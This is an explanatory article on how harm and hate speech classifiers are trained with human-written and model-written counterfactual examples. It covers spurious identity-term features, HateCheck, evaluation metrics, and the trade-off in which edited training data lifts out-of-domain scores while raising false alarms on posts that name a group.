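# Human-written and model-written counterfactual data for training harm classifiers

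## What harm classifiers learn from, and what a counterfactual example is

A harm classifier is a model that decides whether a text is harmful, which can mean hateful, sexist, toxic or unsafe, depending on what its developers want to catch. Websites use harm classifiers to screen comments and posts. A guard model is a harm classifier that screens users' requests to a language model and the language model's answers. Developers usually train harm classifiers on texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and people or language models can write extra training texts. Some of these are counterfactual examples, which are texts changed as little as possible so that their correct label reverses, as when "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants".

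### Labels, uses and errors

Harm classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes a set of 1.8 million comments from the platform Civil Comments. Up to ten annotators judged each comment, and it counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic or very toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. During training, the model gives each text a score, and the training procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts the model's internal weights so that scores rise for toxic texts and fall for the rest. The developers then pick a threshold, and any text that scores above it counts as harmful. The model receives only the texts and their labels, with no explanation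 of why a text is harmful, so it can learn to use any property of the texts that helps predict the label.

The best-known harm classifier is Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Social scientists used it to measure incivility, and AI developers used it to filter toxic text from language models' training data and to evaluate the trained models' output. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service. Large platforms have begun to use language models for this work instead. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June 2026 such models had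 replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests.

A classifier can fail by letting harmful text through (a false negative) or by flagging harmless text (a false positive). False negatives let through online abuse, which drives people out of public discussion, damages their mental health and can feed violence. The people harmed by false positives are easier to overlook. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) points out that they are often minorities and activists. People who report abuse tend to repeat it, and people who write about their own lives name the group they belong to, so a classifier can mistake their texts for abuse. When a classifier filters a language model's training data, a false positive removes harmless text. When it guards a chatbot, a false positive can make the chatbot refuse a harmless question, such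 as how to kill a frozen computer process. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) links such refusals to guard models that rely on alarming words without accounting for context.

Meta and its employees disagree about which kind of moderation error is growing. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the new systems often take down posts they should leave up. Meta says the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do and find 10% more violations. The 13% figure does not separate out harmless posts that were removed, which is the error the employees were complaining about.

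### Measuring the errors

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.59. It is low if either precision or recall is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%.

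The classifier gets 89% of all texts right, but one that never flags anything would get 90%. Macro F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 for harmful texts (0.59) and the F1 for harmless texts (0.94), so that the rarer class counts equally. The classifier's macro F1 is 0.76, compared with 0.47 for one that never flags anything.

Unlike the false positive rate, precision also depends on how rare harm is. On a site where only 10 texts in 1,000 are harmful, the same classifier catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 others. Its false positive rate is still 10%, but its precision drops to about 7%. Precision measured on a test set that is half hateful is therefore a poor guide to what share of removals on a real site are justified.

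### How a group's name comes to predict hate

Suppose 100 posts all name the same social group. Ninety are hateful and ten are harmless. The group's name is an identity term, a word that names a social group and appears in both hateful and harmless texts. A model trained on these posts, alongside many harmless posts that name no group, can classify 90 of the 100 correctly just by flagging every post that contains the name.

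The name is then a spurious feature, meaning a property that is correlated with a label in the training data but does not make a text harmful. A core feature is a property that does bear on whether a text is harmful, such as an expression of contempt for the group. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) defines the distinction causally: a feature is spurious if changing only that feature would not change the correct label. For example, a hateful post is still hateful if the group's name is replaced with another group's.

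Real data can be nearly this lopsided. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If that rate held across the whole dataset, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Early classifiers trained on this data gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

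Suppose each of the 100 invented posts gets one label-reversing edit that keeps the name. The 90 hateful posts yield 90 harmless edits, and the 10 harmless posts yield 10 hateful edits, so the originals and edits together make 200 posts, 100 hateful and 100 harmless. The name no longer predicts the label, but contempt still does, because each edit had to add or remove it.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the theory behind this count. A word on its own carries no information about the label when the labels split evenly among the texts that contain it, so that p(y | x) = 0.5, where x is the presence of the word and y is the label. In the invented posts, the probability of the hateful label starts at 0.9, and the edits bring it to 0.5. The theory models a biased collection as one that starts with an even split and then rejects a share r of the harmless texts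 containing the word. The hateful share of the remaining texts is 1/(2 − r), so a rejection rate of about 89% produces the 90-to-10 split. Collecting more posts in the old way would not have helped, because this share does not depend on the size of the collection.

All of this assumes that the edits are correct. Suppose 20 of the 90 supposedly harmless edits are still hateful. Wrong labels like these are called label noise. The name still appears in 100 posts labeled hateful and 100 labeled harmless, so a check on identity terms would not find the problem. But the set now holds 120 contemptuous posts, 20 of them labeled harmless, so the model learns that contempt, the core feature, is sometimes harmless.

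Edits can also be correct but too similar to one another. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) treats a text as a point with core and spurious coordinates, and an edit as a displacement. The ideal edit changes only the core coordinates. Editors under time pressure rely on a few habits, such as replacing "hate" with "love", so they change only one or two of the core coordinates. Gardner and colleagues add that an editor's habits can create new spurious features. For example, if most harmless edits contain "love", that word begins to predict harmlessness.

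Researchers disagree about which features count as core. Gardner and colleagues hold that no single word should determine a label, because a competent reader always weighs context. On that view, even "disgusting" is spurious by itself. Sen and colleagues count identity terms among the core features of hate speech. They have a point, because an insult aimed at nobody in particular is not hate speech. Naming a group is therefore nearly necessary for hate speech, though far from sufficient.

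Ordinary testing tends to hide a spurious feature because it uses in-domain test data, which come from the same source as the training data and share its accidental patterns. If developers set aside some of the original posts for testing, about 90% of those will be hateful too, and the rule "flag the name" will look 90% accurate. The rule can do much worse on out-of-domain test data, which come from another source. On a forum where the group's own members talk, perhaps 10% of the posts that name the group are hateful, so the rule is right about those posts only 10% of the time.

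### HateCheck

Another way to expose such rules is to write test cases where they fail. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a suite of 3,728 short English cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 not. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. They drew up 29 tests in 11 classes, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as friendly remarks about a group, negated hate, posts that quote a hateful sentence to condemn it, and complaints about objects such as cauliflower.

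Most cases in *HateCheck* come from templates with a slot for the group, filled in equal numbers with women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled each of 3,901 draft cases. *HateCheck* dropped the 22 cases where fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with everything else made from the same templates. It also leaves out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and anything that needs context beyond the text. It covers only English, but *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages.

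Because 69% of the cases in *HateCheck* are hateful, a classifier that flags everything gets 69% of them right, so scores on the harmless cases should be checked separately. The cases average nine words, while real posts are often longer and messier. *HateCheck* also creates every harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, which is how people make counterfactual examples. If a classifier trained on counterfactual examples scores higher on *HateCheck*, some of the gain may come from the similarity between its training data and the test cases.

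### Who writes the extra examples, and why

Harmful text is rare, and the hateful text in any collection is spread unevenly across the groups it targets. About 92% of the Civil Comments set is non-toxic. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one widely used set of posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances, while the ten least frequent together account for 2.7%. A classifier trained on this set has very few examples of hate against those ten groups to learn from.

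Human labour is the next obstacle. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each edited film review, and in pilot studies a review took a worker about five minutes. At those rates, one edit for each of the 127,820 Wikipedia comments would cost about $83,000 and take more than 10,000 hours, though comments are shorter than reviews and might go faster. The workers would also be reading abuse all day. In *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) give annotators' exposure to harmful material as one reason to generate data by machine, and the privacy of people who write real posts as another. They caution that a model can reproduce fragments of the texts it learned from, so machine-written data are not private by default.

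Original data are the labelled human-written texts from which edits, paraphrases or new examples are made. A synthetic example is any training text written by a model. Extra training texts can be made in four ways, which affect the 90-to-10 count quite differently.

- **Human edits.** A person rewrites a text so that the opposite label applies. Kaushik and colleagues, who ran the first experiments with such edits, also told their workers to keep the text coherent and to change nothing without need.
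- **Model edits.** A language model does the same job. The edits may be minimal, or looser, as in the work of Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, who allowed larger changes to get more natural and varied text. Either way, if the edits are correct and keep the name, the count comes out even.
- **Model paraphrases.** A language model rewords a text and the label should stay as it was. Johansson and colleagues cite a project in which GPT-3 rephrased tweets with features of African American English. One paraphrase per post turns 90 to 10 into 180 to 20. The wording is more varied and the name predicts hate exactly as well as before.
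- **New texts.** A language model writes from an instruction, with no particular original to alter. Zhang and colleagues had eight models write about 34 identity groups. Developers can order as many harmless texts about a group as hateful ones, and so set the count themselves, provided the model writes what they ordered.

That condition applies to every synthetic example. An edit may fail to reverse the label, a paraphrase may soften an insult until it is no longer one, and a model asked to write hate speech may argue for tolerance instead. A common remedy is classifier filtering, which discards synthetic examples whose intended label an existing classifier does not confirm. However, the existing classifier is most likely to reject the cases it gets wrong, and those may be the ones a new classifier most needs. Filtering can therefore reduce diversity, or how varied the examples are. Researchers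 measure diversity within one text or across the whole set, and the two can differ because a thousand texts can each use a rich vocabulary while all making the same remark.

Developers must also decide whether to add the new examples to the original data or replace some of it. Adding them keeps all the original data but makes the training set larger, so an improvement might come from the size alone. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 presumed harmless texts chosen to balance identity terms, and they controlled for size by training another model with 4,620 randomly chosen texts instead. Replacing data keeps the size fixed, which isolates the effect of the edits but gives up some original texts. Sen and colleagues took this approach, training their hate speech classifiers on roughly half original texts and half edits.

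The number of posts replaced also matters. Replacing 50 of the 100 invented posts with their edits, choosing hateful and harmless posts in proportion, leaves 50 hateful and 50 harmless posts. Replacing all 100 flips the counts to 10 hateful and 90 harmless, so the name then predicts harmlessness. When training uses only edited texts, Gardner and colleagues recommend edits that reverse the label only about half the time.

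## Human-edited examples: better transfer to new data, more false alarms

Kaushik and colleagues first tried counterfactual examples on film reviews, where it is easy to check whether an edit has reversed the label. Other researchers then applied the method to sexist and hateful posts. Classifiers trained on human-edited examples usually did better on out-of-domain test data, but most also flagged more harmless posts that mention women or a minority.

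### Film reviews and inference pairs

Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of reviews from the film site IMDb to keep the work manageable, then took 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk edited each review to reverse its opinion while changing as little else as possible. Over four weeks, the researchers read every edit, rejected about 2%, and picked one edit per review at random. They accepted neither edit for 60 reviews. That left 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews, of which 1,707 were used for training and 488 for testing.

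The workers found many ways to reverse an opinion. Some changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic", some put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, and some raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. When two workers edited the same review, the overlap between the words they changed averaged about a quarter, falling from 42% in the shortest reviews to 16% in the longest.

Classifiers trained on only original or only edited reviews did badly on the other kind. A support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, classified 80% of original test reviews correctly after training on the 1,707 originals, but only 51% of the edited ones, about the same as guessing. After training on the edited reviews alone, it got 91% of edited reviews right and 58% of originals. Training on both brought it to 84% on originals and 87% on edits. The classifier trained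 on originals did badly on edits because, as its word weights show, it had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with complaints. Workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each appeared about equally often under both labels and stopped affecting the classification.

In a fairer test, Kaushik and colleagues held the amount of training data fixed and tested classifiers on text from other sources. They compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals plus their edits. One classifier was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often train further to classify text. With edits, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five classifiers and these three sources, the edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. On ordinary IMDb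 reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.5%.

BERT could tell an edited review from an original 77% of the time, so editing leaves traces that a classifier might learn. Some edits may also be incomplete. In tests for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), current language models were 94% to 98% accurate on most texts in published counterfactual pairs, but only 78% to 90% accurate on reviews that people had edited from negative to positive. When the models got these reviews wrong, their explanations often mentioned leftover sarcasm or negativity. The same could easily happen when someone edits a hateful post to make it harmless.

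Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit examples of natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers rewrote one of the two sentences, and three other workers checked each new label. This gave 6,664 edited training pairs. The edits made a well-known shortcut, guessing from the hypothesis alone, less useful. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 69% of the standard test right, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common answer, and retraining it on data with the edits cut its accuracy to 44%. BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs got 45% of pairs with an edited premise right. When most of its training pairs were edits, it got 65% right, but its accuracy on original pairs fell from 78% to 74%. These test pairs came from the same collection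 as the training pairs, and later researchers who trained on the edited pairs and tested on out-of-domain inference data found no gain.

### Why editing one core feature can hide another

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Nitish Joshi and He He set out to explain the mixed results. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, so the hypothesis "the two children are eating" follows. A worker can edit the hypothesis so that it no longer follows by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If workers always change the verb, a classifier can do well by checking only the verb, and it will then miss the change to "three children".

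In their mathematical model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A text's core coordinates follow a normal distribution centred on y·c, and its spurious coordinates follow one centred on y·s, where c and s are fixed vectors. Only the relation between the core coordinates and the label carries over to new data. A linear classifier fitted to the original data gives weight to both kinds of coordinate, because both predict y. The ideal edit shifts the core coordinates by −2y·c, the difference between the centre of the text's own class and the centre of the other, and leaves the spurious coordinates unchanged. When the original and edited texts are combined, each spurious value appears equally often with both labels, so a classifier fitted to them gives the spurious coordinates zero weight.

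Suppose the edits change only some of the core coordinates. The others stay the same while the label reverses, as the spurious ones do, so they lose their weight too. Whether the edits help overall depends on how much of the core signal they change. Set the lengths of c and s and all the noise variances to 1, and let a be the edited features' share of c's squared length. Measure error as the average squared gap between a classifier's output and the ideal classifier's, on new data where the spurious coordinates carry no information. The error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits. If the edits change a quarter of the core signal, the error is 0.30, nearly twice the error without edits. By these formulas, incomplete edits increase the error whenever a is below one half. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.767, which does not follow from their definitions.

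To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted the workers' inference edits into six types. A negation edit adds or removes a word such as "not", and a quantifier edit changes a number word. A lexical edit swaps a few words for others of the same grammatical class. An insert edit only adds words, and a delete edit only removes them. A resemantic edit replaces a short phrase without changing the rest of the sentence. There were 2,760 resemantic examples but only 200 with negation.

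They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. A baseline model trained on a similar number of original pairs and no edits. They called a test set aligned if its edits were of the type used in training, and unaligned if they were of another type. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model got right.

| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
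|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75 | 75 | 77 | 74 | 69 | 66 |
| With lexical edits | 80 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| With insert edits | 68 | 79 | 71 | 66 | 55 | 70 |
| With resemantic edits | 77 | 76 | 75 | 71 | 67 | 70 |

Training on lexical or insert edits improved accuracy on edits of the same type and mostly lowered it on other types. Insert edits lowered accuracy on negation edits by 14 points. Resemantic edits did less damage, probably because replacing a phrase can make the same changes as several other types of edit. Narrow edits did little harm on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where edits made up only 683 of 9,427 training examples. Lexical edits even raised accuracy there on quantifier edits from 61% to 71%. Training on one type of edit can therefore improve accuracy on another, but developers can't rely on it.

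With the total held at 1,400 examples, using more types of edit raised accuracy on an outside inference collection. Adding more edits without more variety helped less. Edited data beat original data only below about 2,000 examples, presumably because each new original brings new wording while workers keep making the same few kinds of change. The stronger classifier, RoBERTa, also benefited less from the edits. On the outside collection, it did worse with edits than without (70.0% and 73.8%), while BERT scored about the same (60.2% and 59.7%).

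The workers' edits even strengthened one spurious feature. In the original inference data, hypotheses containing "not" or "no" were usually contradictions, and the edits made this pattern more common. Accuracy on outside examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions fell from 63% to 56%. Two later papers, *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) and *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), describe the same loss of unedited core features and call it myopia.

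### Getting more varied edits

If narrow edits are the problem, one remedy is to relax the requirement that edits be minimal. Howard and colleagues did this, and their looser edits worked better than minimal ones on out-of-domain sentiment data. Another remedy is to give the editor new words to work with. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) did this by combining a search engine with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

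The search engine looks for sentences that resemble a review but express the opposite opinion. Dixit and colleagues trained it on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues. Training moved the representation of each original review closer to that of its edit and away from those of paraphrases with the same meaning. Given a complaint about an opaque and boring sequel, the search engine might find "The most delightful trailer ever" among some eight million sentences from film and Yelp reviews. A short program then reduces the retrieved sentences to a list of words. GPT-3 writes the edit using the review, the word list, the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers, and four worked examples.

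Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 of these edits to the full IMDb training set and compared them with human edits of the same reviews. On another set of film reviews, DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, was 84.6% accurate without edits, 88.2% with human edits and 90.8% with CORE's. On tweets, the figures were 75.3%, 75.8% and 78.1%. Edits from GPT-3 without the search engine worked about as well as human edits on both. On test reviews that people had edited, human edits still gave higher accuracy than CORE's (88.5% against 86.4%).

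This happened even though the model's edits were much noisier. When Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 41% of the film review edits had the wrong label. But there were only about 7% as many edits as originals, so the edits added around 700 wrong labels to a set of some 27,000 texts. If half the training data were edits, the same error rate would leave about a fifth of it mislabeled.

Dixit and colleagues credit the variety of the edits. Their main measure of variety compares each edit with its own original, though, so it mostly shows that CORE changed more of the text. Better evidence is that CORE's edits contained fewer single words that predict the label than the human edits did. The search engine can help people too, since workers who saw its results while editing 200 inference examples changed the originals more than workers who did not. CORE's experiments covered only film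 reviews and inference. The direct comparisons of human and model edits of sexist and hateful posts came later.

### Editing sexist and hateful posts

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, collected edits of sexist tweets. They first checked the labels against definitions of sexism from psychological questionnaires, with five workers reading each text. Of 678 tweets that earlier researchers had labelled as hostile sexism, the workers found only 278 sexist. Many of the rest were rude but not sexist, including many insults aimed at a television presenter called Kat.

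Workers then removed the sexism from the sexist texts with as few changes as possible, for 20 cents an edit. For example, they could change a claim that men are usually smarter than women to say that the two are usually equally smart, or that men are usually taller. They produced 2,247 edits of 1,303 texts. Other workers judged 2.3% of the edits still sexist, and the researchers discarded those. Nobody edited harmless posts to make them sexist.

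A classifier could score well on earlier collections of tweets about sexism without learning much about sexism. Flagging every tweet that contained a gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress", scored 73% macro F1 on those collections with their original labels. A logistic regression, which weights words, scored about 90% on ordinary test tweets but less than 70% when edited tweets replaced the non-sexist ones.

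Samory and colleagues then replaced half of the non-sexist training texts with edits. The classifiers did as well or better on both ordinary and edited tweets. On the questionnaire statements, which are worded very differently from tweets, BERT's best F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.63. The name "Kat" disappeared from the words that most strongly indicated a harmless tweet, and "people", "kid" and "person" moved up. But gendered words also gained weight as signs of sexism, with "girl" rising from 2.94 to 3.28 and "man" from 2.05 to 2.80. The classifier had dropped one spurious feature but relied more on words that also appear in many harmless tweets.

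Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used trained staff instead of crowdworkers. Twenty annotators, paid £16 an hour, worked flexibly over four months and produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. In each of four rounds, they tried to write texts that a RoBERTa classifier would get wrong, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. From the second round on, half the texts (about 15,000) were edits.

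The annotators had to keep their edits realistic, make sure the new label clearly applied, and vary the kinds of change. Within those limits, they had to change as little as possible. They often changed the target of an attack from a minority to something like "the local council". They also turned hostility into praise, negated an attack, or quoted a hateful remark to comment on it. A second annotator checked each edit, and an expert reviewed any that the second annotator objected to. The researchers later found only 18 edits that had failed to change the label.

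Accuracy on *HateCheck* rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. On the harmless cases alone, the last classifier scored 93%, while the second, which had trained on the annotators' new texts but no edits, scored 67%. Edits may teach a classifier not to flag harmless posts, but other things also changed between rounds. The later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, and some of the writing drew on real hateful forums. Vidgen and colleagues did not train a version without the edits, so their results don't show that the edits alone caused the gain. They also warn that *HateCheck* was not a fully independent test. In the second round, annotators followed suggestions based on known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, and *HateCheck* tests many of the same weaknesses. After removing capitals and punctuation, the researchers found 21 matches between their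 data and *HateCheck*.

### Changing the target or changing the rest

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained classifiers on both collections. They replaced original texts with edited ones, keeping the training sets the same size, and tested only on unedited texts. Training with edited texts raised BERT's macro F1 on out-of-domain data from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. In-domain scores fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech.

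The researchers also sorted the edits by what had changed. Direct edits alter the construct, their term for what a classifier should detect. For sexism, these were changes to gendered words, and for hate speech, changes to identity terms and slurs. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport", and an insult to immigrants became an insult to "my brother". All other edits counted as indirect, including added negations and changes to emotional words. The division is slightly odd, because turning "hate" into "love" counts as indirect even though it removes the hostility.

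The sorting relied on word lists and was right for 89 of the 100 pairs that the researchers checked. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word, but only 23% of the hate speech edits changed an identity term. An emotional word changed in 55% of the hate speech edits, and a single edit could change both kinds of word.

In 2021 Sen and colleagues saw direct edits mainly as a strength. For sexism, classifiers trained on direct edits did best on new data, while for hate speech a mixture did best. The strongest features in the logistic regression also looked better with edits. Its top features for sexism included "football" when it was trained without edits, but training with edits brought in more gendered words, which the researchers counted as core features. They noted, however, that promoting such words could lead a classifier to flag people who describe their own experience of abuse.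 In tests with logistic regression, scores on new data rose as edits replaced originals, but only up to a point, and Sen and colleagues recommend about half of each.

A different technique is also called counterfactual data. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes changing the identity terms in Dutch posts while preserving the meaning of the rest. Swapping in another protected group doesn't change the label, so this technique makes the data more balanced across groups but doesn't supply harmless versions of harmful posts.

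### False alarms on posts that name a group

The following year, Sen and colleagues measured the risk they had noted. They tested classifiers on posts that all contained gendered words or identity terms, some harmful and some not. The sexism posts came from a 2021 research competition and the hate speech posts from a 2019 one, so both sets were out-of-domain. Sen and colleagues also tested the classifiers on *HateCheck*, using only the cases about women for the sexism classifiers. Each cell below gives the result for training on original data first, then the result for training with edits.

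| Test posts | Classifier | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Share of harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, gendered words | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, gendered words | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
| Hate speech, identity terms | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, identity terms | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 |
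| Sexism, *HateCheck* | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Sexism, *HateCheck* | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 |
| Hate speech, *HateCheck* | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Hate speech, *HateCheck* | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 |

Macro F1 rose in all eight comparisons, and the false positive rate rose in seven. The top row covers 1,178 sexist and 1,046 non-sexist posts. BERT trained on the original data caught about 424 of the sexist posts and wrongly flagged about 167 of the non-sexist ones. When the training data included human edits, it caught about 789 and wrongly flagged about 387.

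More than half of those test posts were sexist, which makes the trade-off look better than it would on most websites. Suppose only 100 of every 1,000 posts with gendered words are sexist. At the same error rates, training with edits would catch 31 more sexist posts and wrongly flag 189 more harmless ones, or about six extra false alarms for each extra sexist post caught.

The tradeoff was milder for hate speech. On a set of 625 hateful and 865 harmless posts with identity terms, BERT caught about 125 more hateful posts when trained with human-edited examples, but wrongly flagged about 61 more harmless ones. Without those examples, the logistic regression had a low false positive rate mainly because it flagged so few posts, missing 93% of the hateful ones.

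Some of the extra false alarms may occur because the classifier flags more posts of every kind. Lowering any classifier's threshold makes it catch more harmful posts and flag more harmless ones. Training with edits raised BERT's catch rate on the sexism posts by 31 points and its false positive rate by 21, so it also got better at telling the two apart. But Sen and colleagues report only one pair of error rates for each classifier, so their results don't show how many harmless posts the classifier trained on original data would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch as much sexism.

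The in-domain results are harder to excuse. On 886 in-domain posts with gendered words, the BERT sexism classifier's false positive rate rose from 0.21 to 0.41 and its macro F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The hate speech classifier's false positive rate rose from zero to 0.10, but that is only four of the 40 harmless posts in that test.

The exception is BERT on the hate speech cases in *HateCheck*, where the false positive rate fell from 0.24 to 0.08, or from about 280 to about 93 of the 1,165 harmless cases. Sen and colleagues found many warm remarks about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", among the cases that the edits had fixed. More than half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, so the classifier had seen many pairs in which the group stayed the same and the feeling changed. The overlap that Vidgen and colleagues warned about probably also helped, since these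 were their edits. On real tweets with identity terms, the same classifier's false positive rate went up.

### Why mixed edits reduce false alarms

To see which edits caused the false alarms, Sen and colleagues trained more classifiers on data that was 20% edits, using only direct edits, only indirect edits or an equal mixture. On *HateCheck*, direct edits led to the highest false positive rates for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, the mixture led to a lower false positive rate than direct edits without lowering macro F1. In-domain, the logistic regression for sexism had a false positive rate of 0.35 with direct edits and 0.25 with the mixture. For BERT, the rates were 0.29 with direct edits, 0.25 with the mixture and 0.21 with original data alone.

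The earlier example shows why direct edits can cause false alarms. It has 100 posts that name one group, of which 90 are contemptuous and hateful and 10 are harmless. Adding one harmless edit of each hateful post brings the total to 190. An editor can make a hateful post harmless by replacing the group and leaving the contempt, so that an insult to immigrants becomes an insult to a brother, or by keeping the group and removing the contempt. The table shows how many of the 190 posts a classifier would get right with each of three simple rules.

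| Edits of the 90 hateful posts | Flag the group's name | Flag contempt | Flag only the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replace the group | 95% | 53% | 100% |
| All remove the contempt | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Half of each | 71% | 76% | 100% |

When every edit replaces the group, a classifier can be right 95% of the time by flagging posts that name the group, and contempt is almost useless as a clue. The classifier can do well without learning much else, so it also flags harmless posts that mention the group. When every edit removes the contempt, the name stops working as a shortcut, but the classifier can still go wrong by treating contempt for anyone as hate speech, including a rude remark about somebody's brother. When half the edits are of each kind, neither shortcut works well, and the classifier has to learn that hate speech combines contempt with a protected group.

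This is the problem of incomplete edits from Joshi and He's model. Here, the two core features are the group and the contempt. The problem may also explain why false alarms rose more for sexism than for hate speech in the BERT results. Most of the sexism edits changed a gendered word, while the hate speech edits were more varied and went in both directions. The two collections also differ in size, source and editors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

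Some recent guard models use examples that keep the alarming words and change the rest. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generated harmless counterparts to harmful requests, with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different intent or framing. It based these on legitimate reasons for asking, such as teaching, journalism or medicine, and dropped the requirement to change as little as possible so that the harmless requests would resemble those of real users.

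## The direct comparison of human edits with edits by ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models could replace people in editing sexist and hateful posts. They took texts that people had already edited, had ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice edit the same texts, and trained classifiers on each kind of edit. On out-of-domain tests, human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and model edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT was the best of the three models, but the original label still fit many of its edits, and the researchers did not remove those edits before training.

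### The original data and the three generators

The sexism data came from Samory and colleagues and the hate speech data from Vidgen and colleagues. The sexism training set had 1,244 sexist and 1,610 non-sexist texts, and the hate speech training set had 6,503 hateful and 5,759 harmless texts. Samory's workers had only edited sexist texts to make them non-sexist, so Sen and colleagues only used model edits in that direction. The hate speech edits went in both directions.

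Polyjuice is the oldest of the three generators. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), its developers further trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, on existing collections of counterfactual examples. The user supplies a sentence and a code for the kind of change. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle. The first six are the edit types that Joshi and He compared. No code specifies a harmless version of a text, so an edit may or may not reverse the label. Polyjuice's developers reported that the label stayed the same 40% to 63% of the time, depending on the task.

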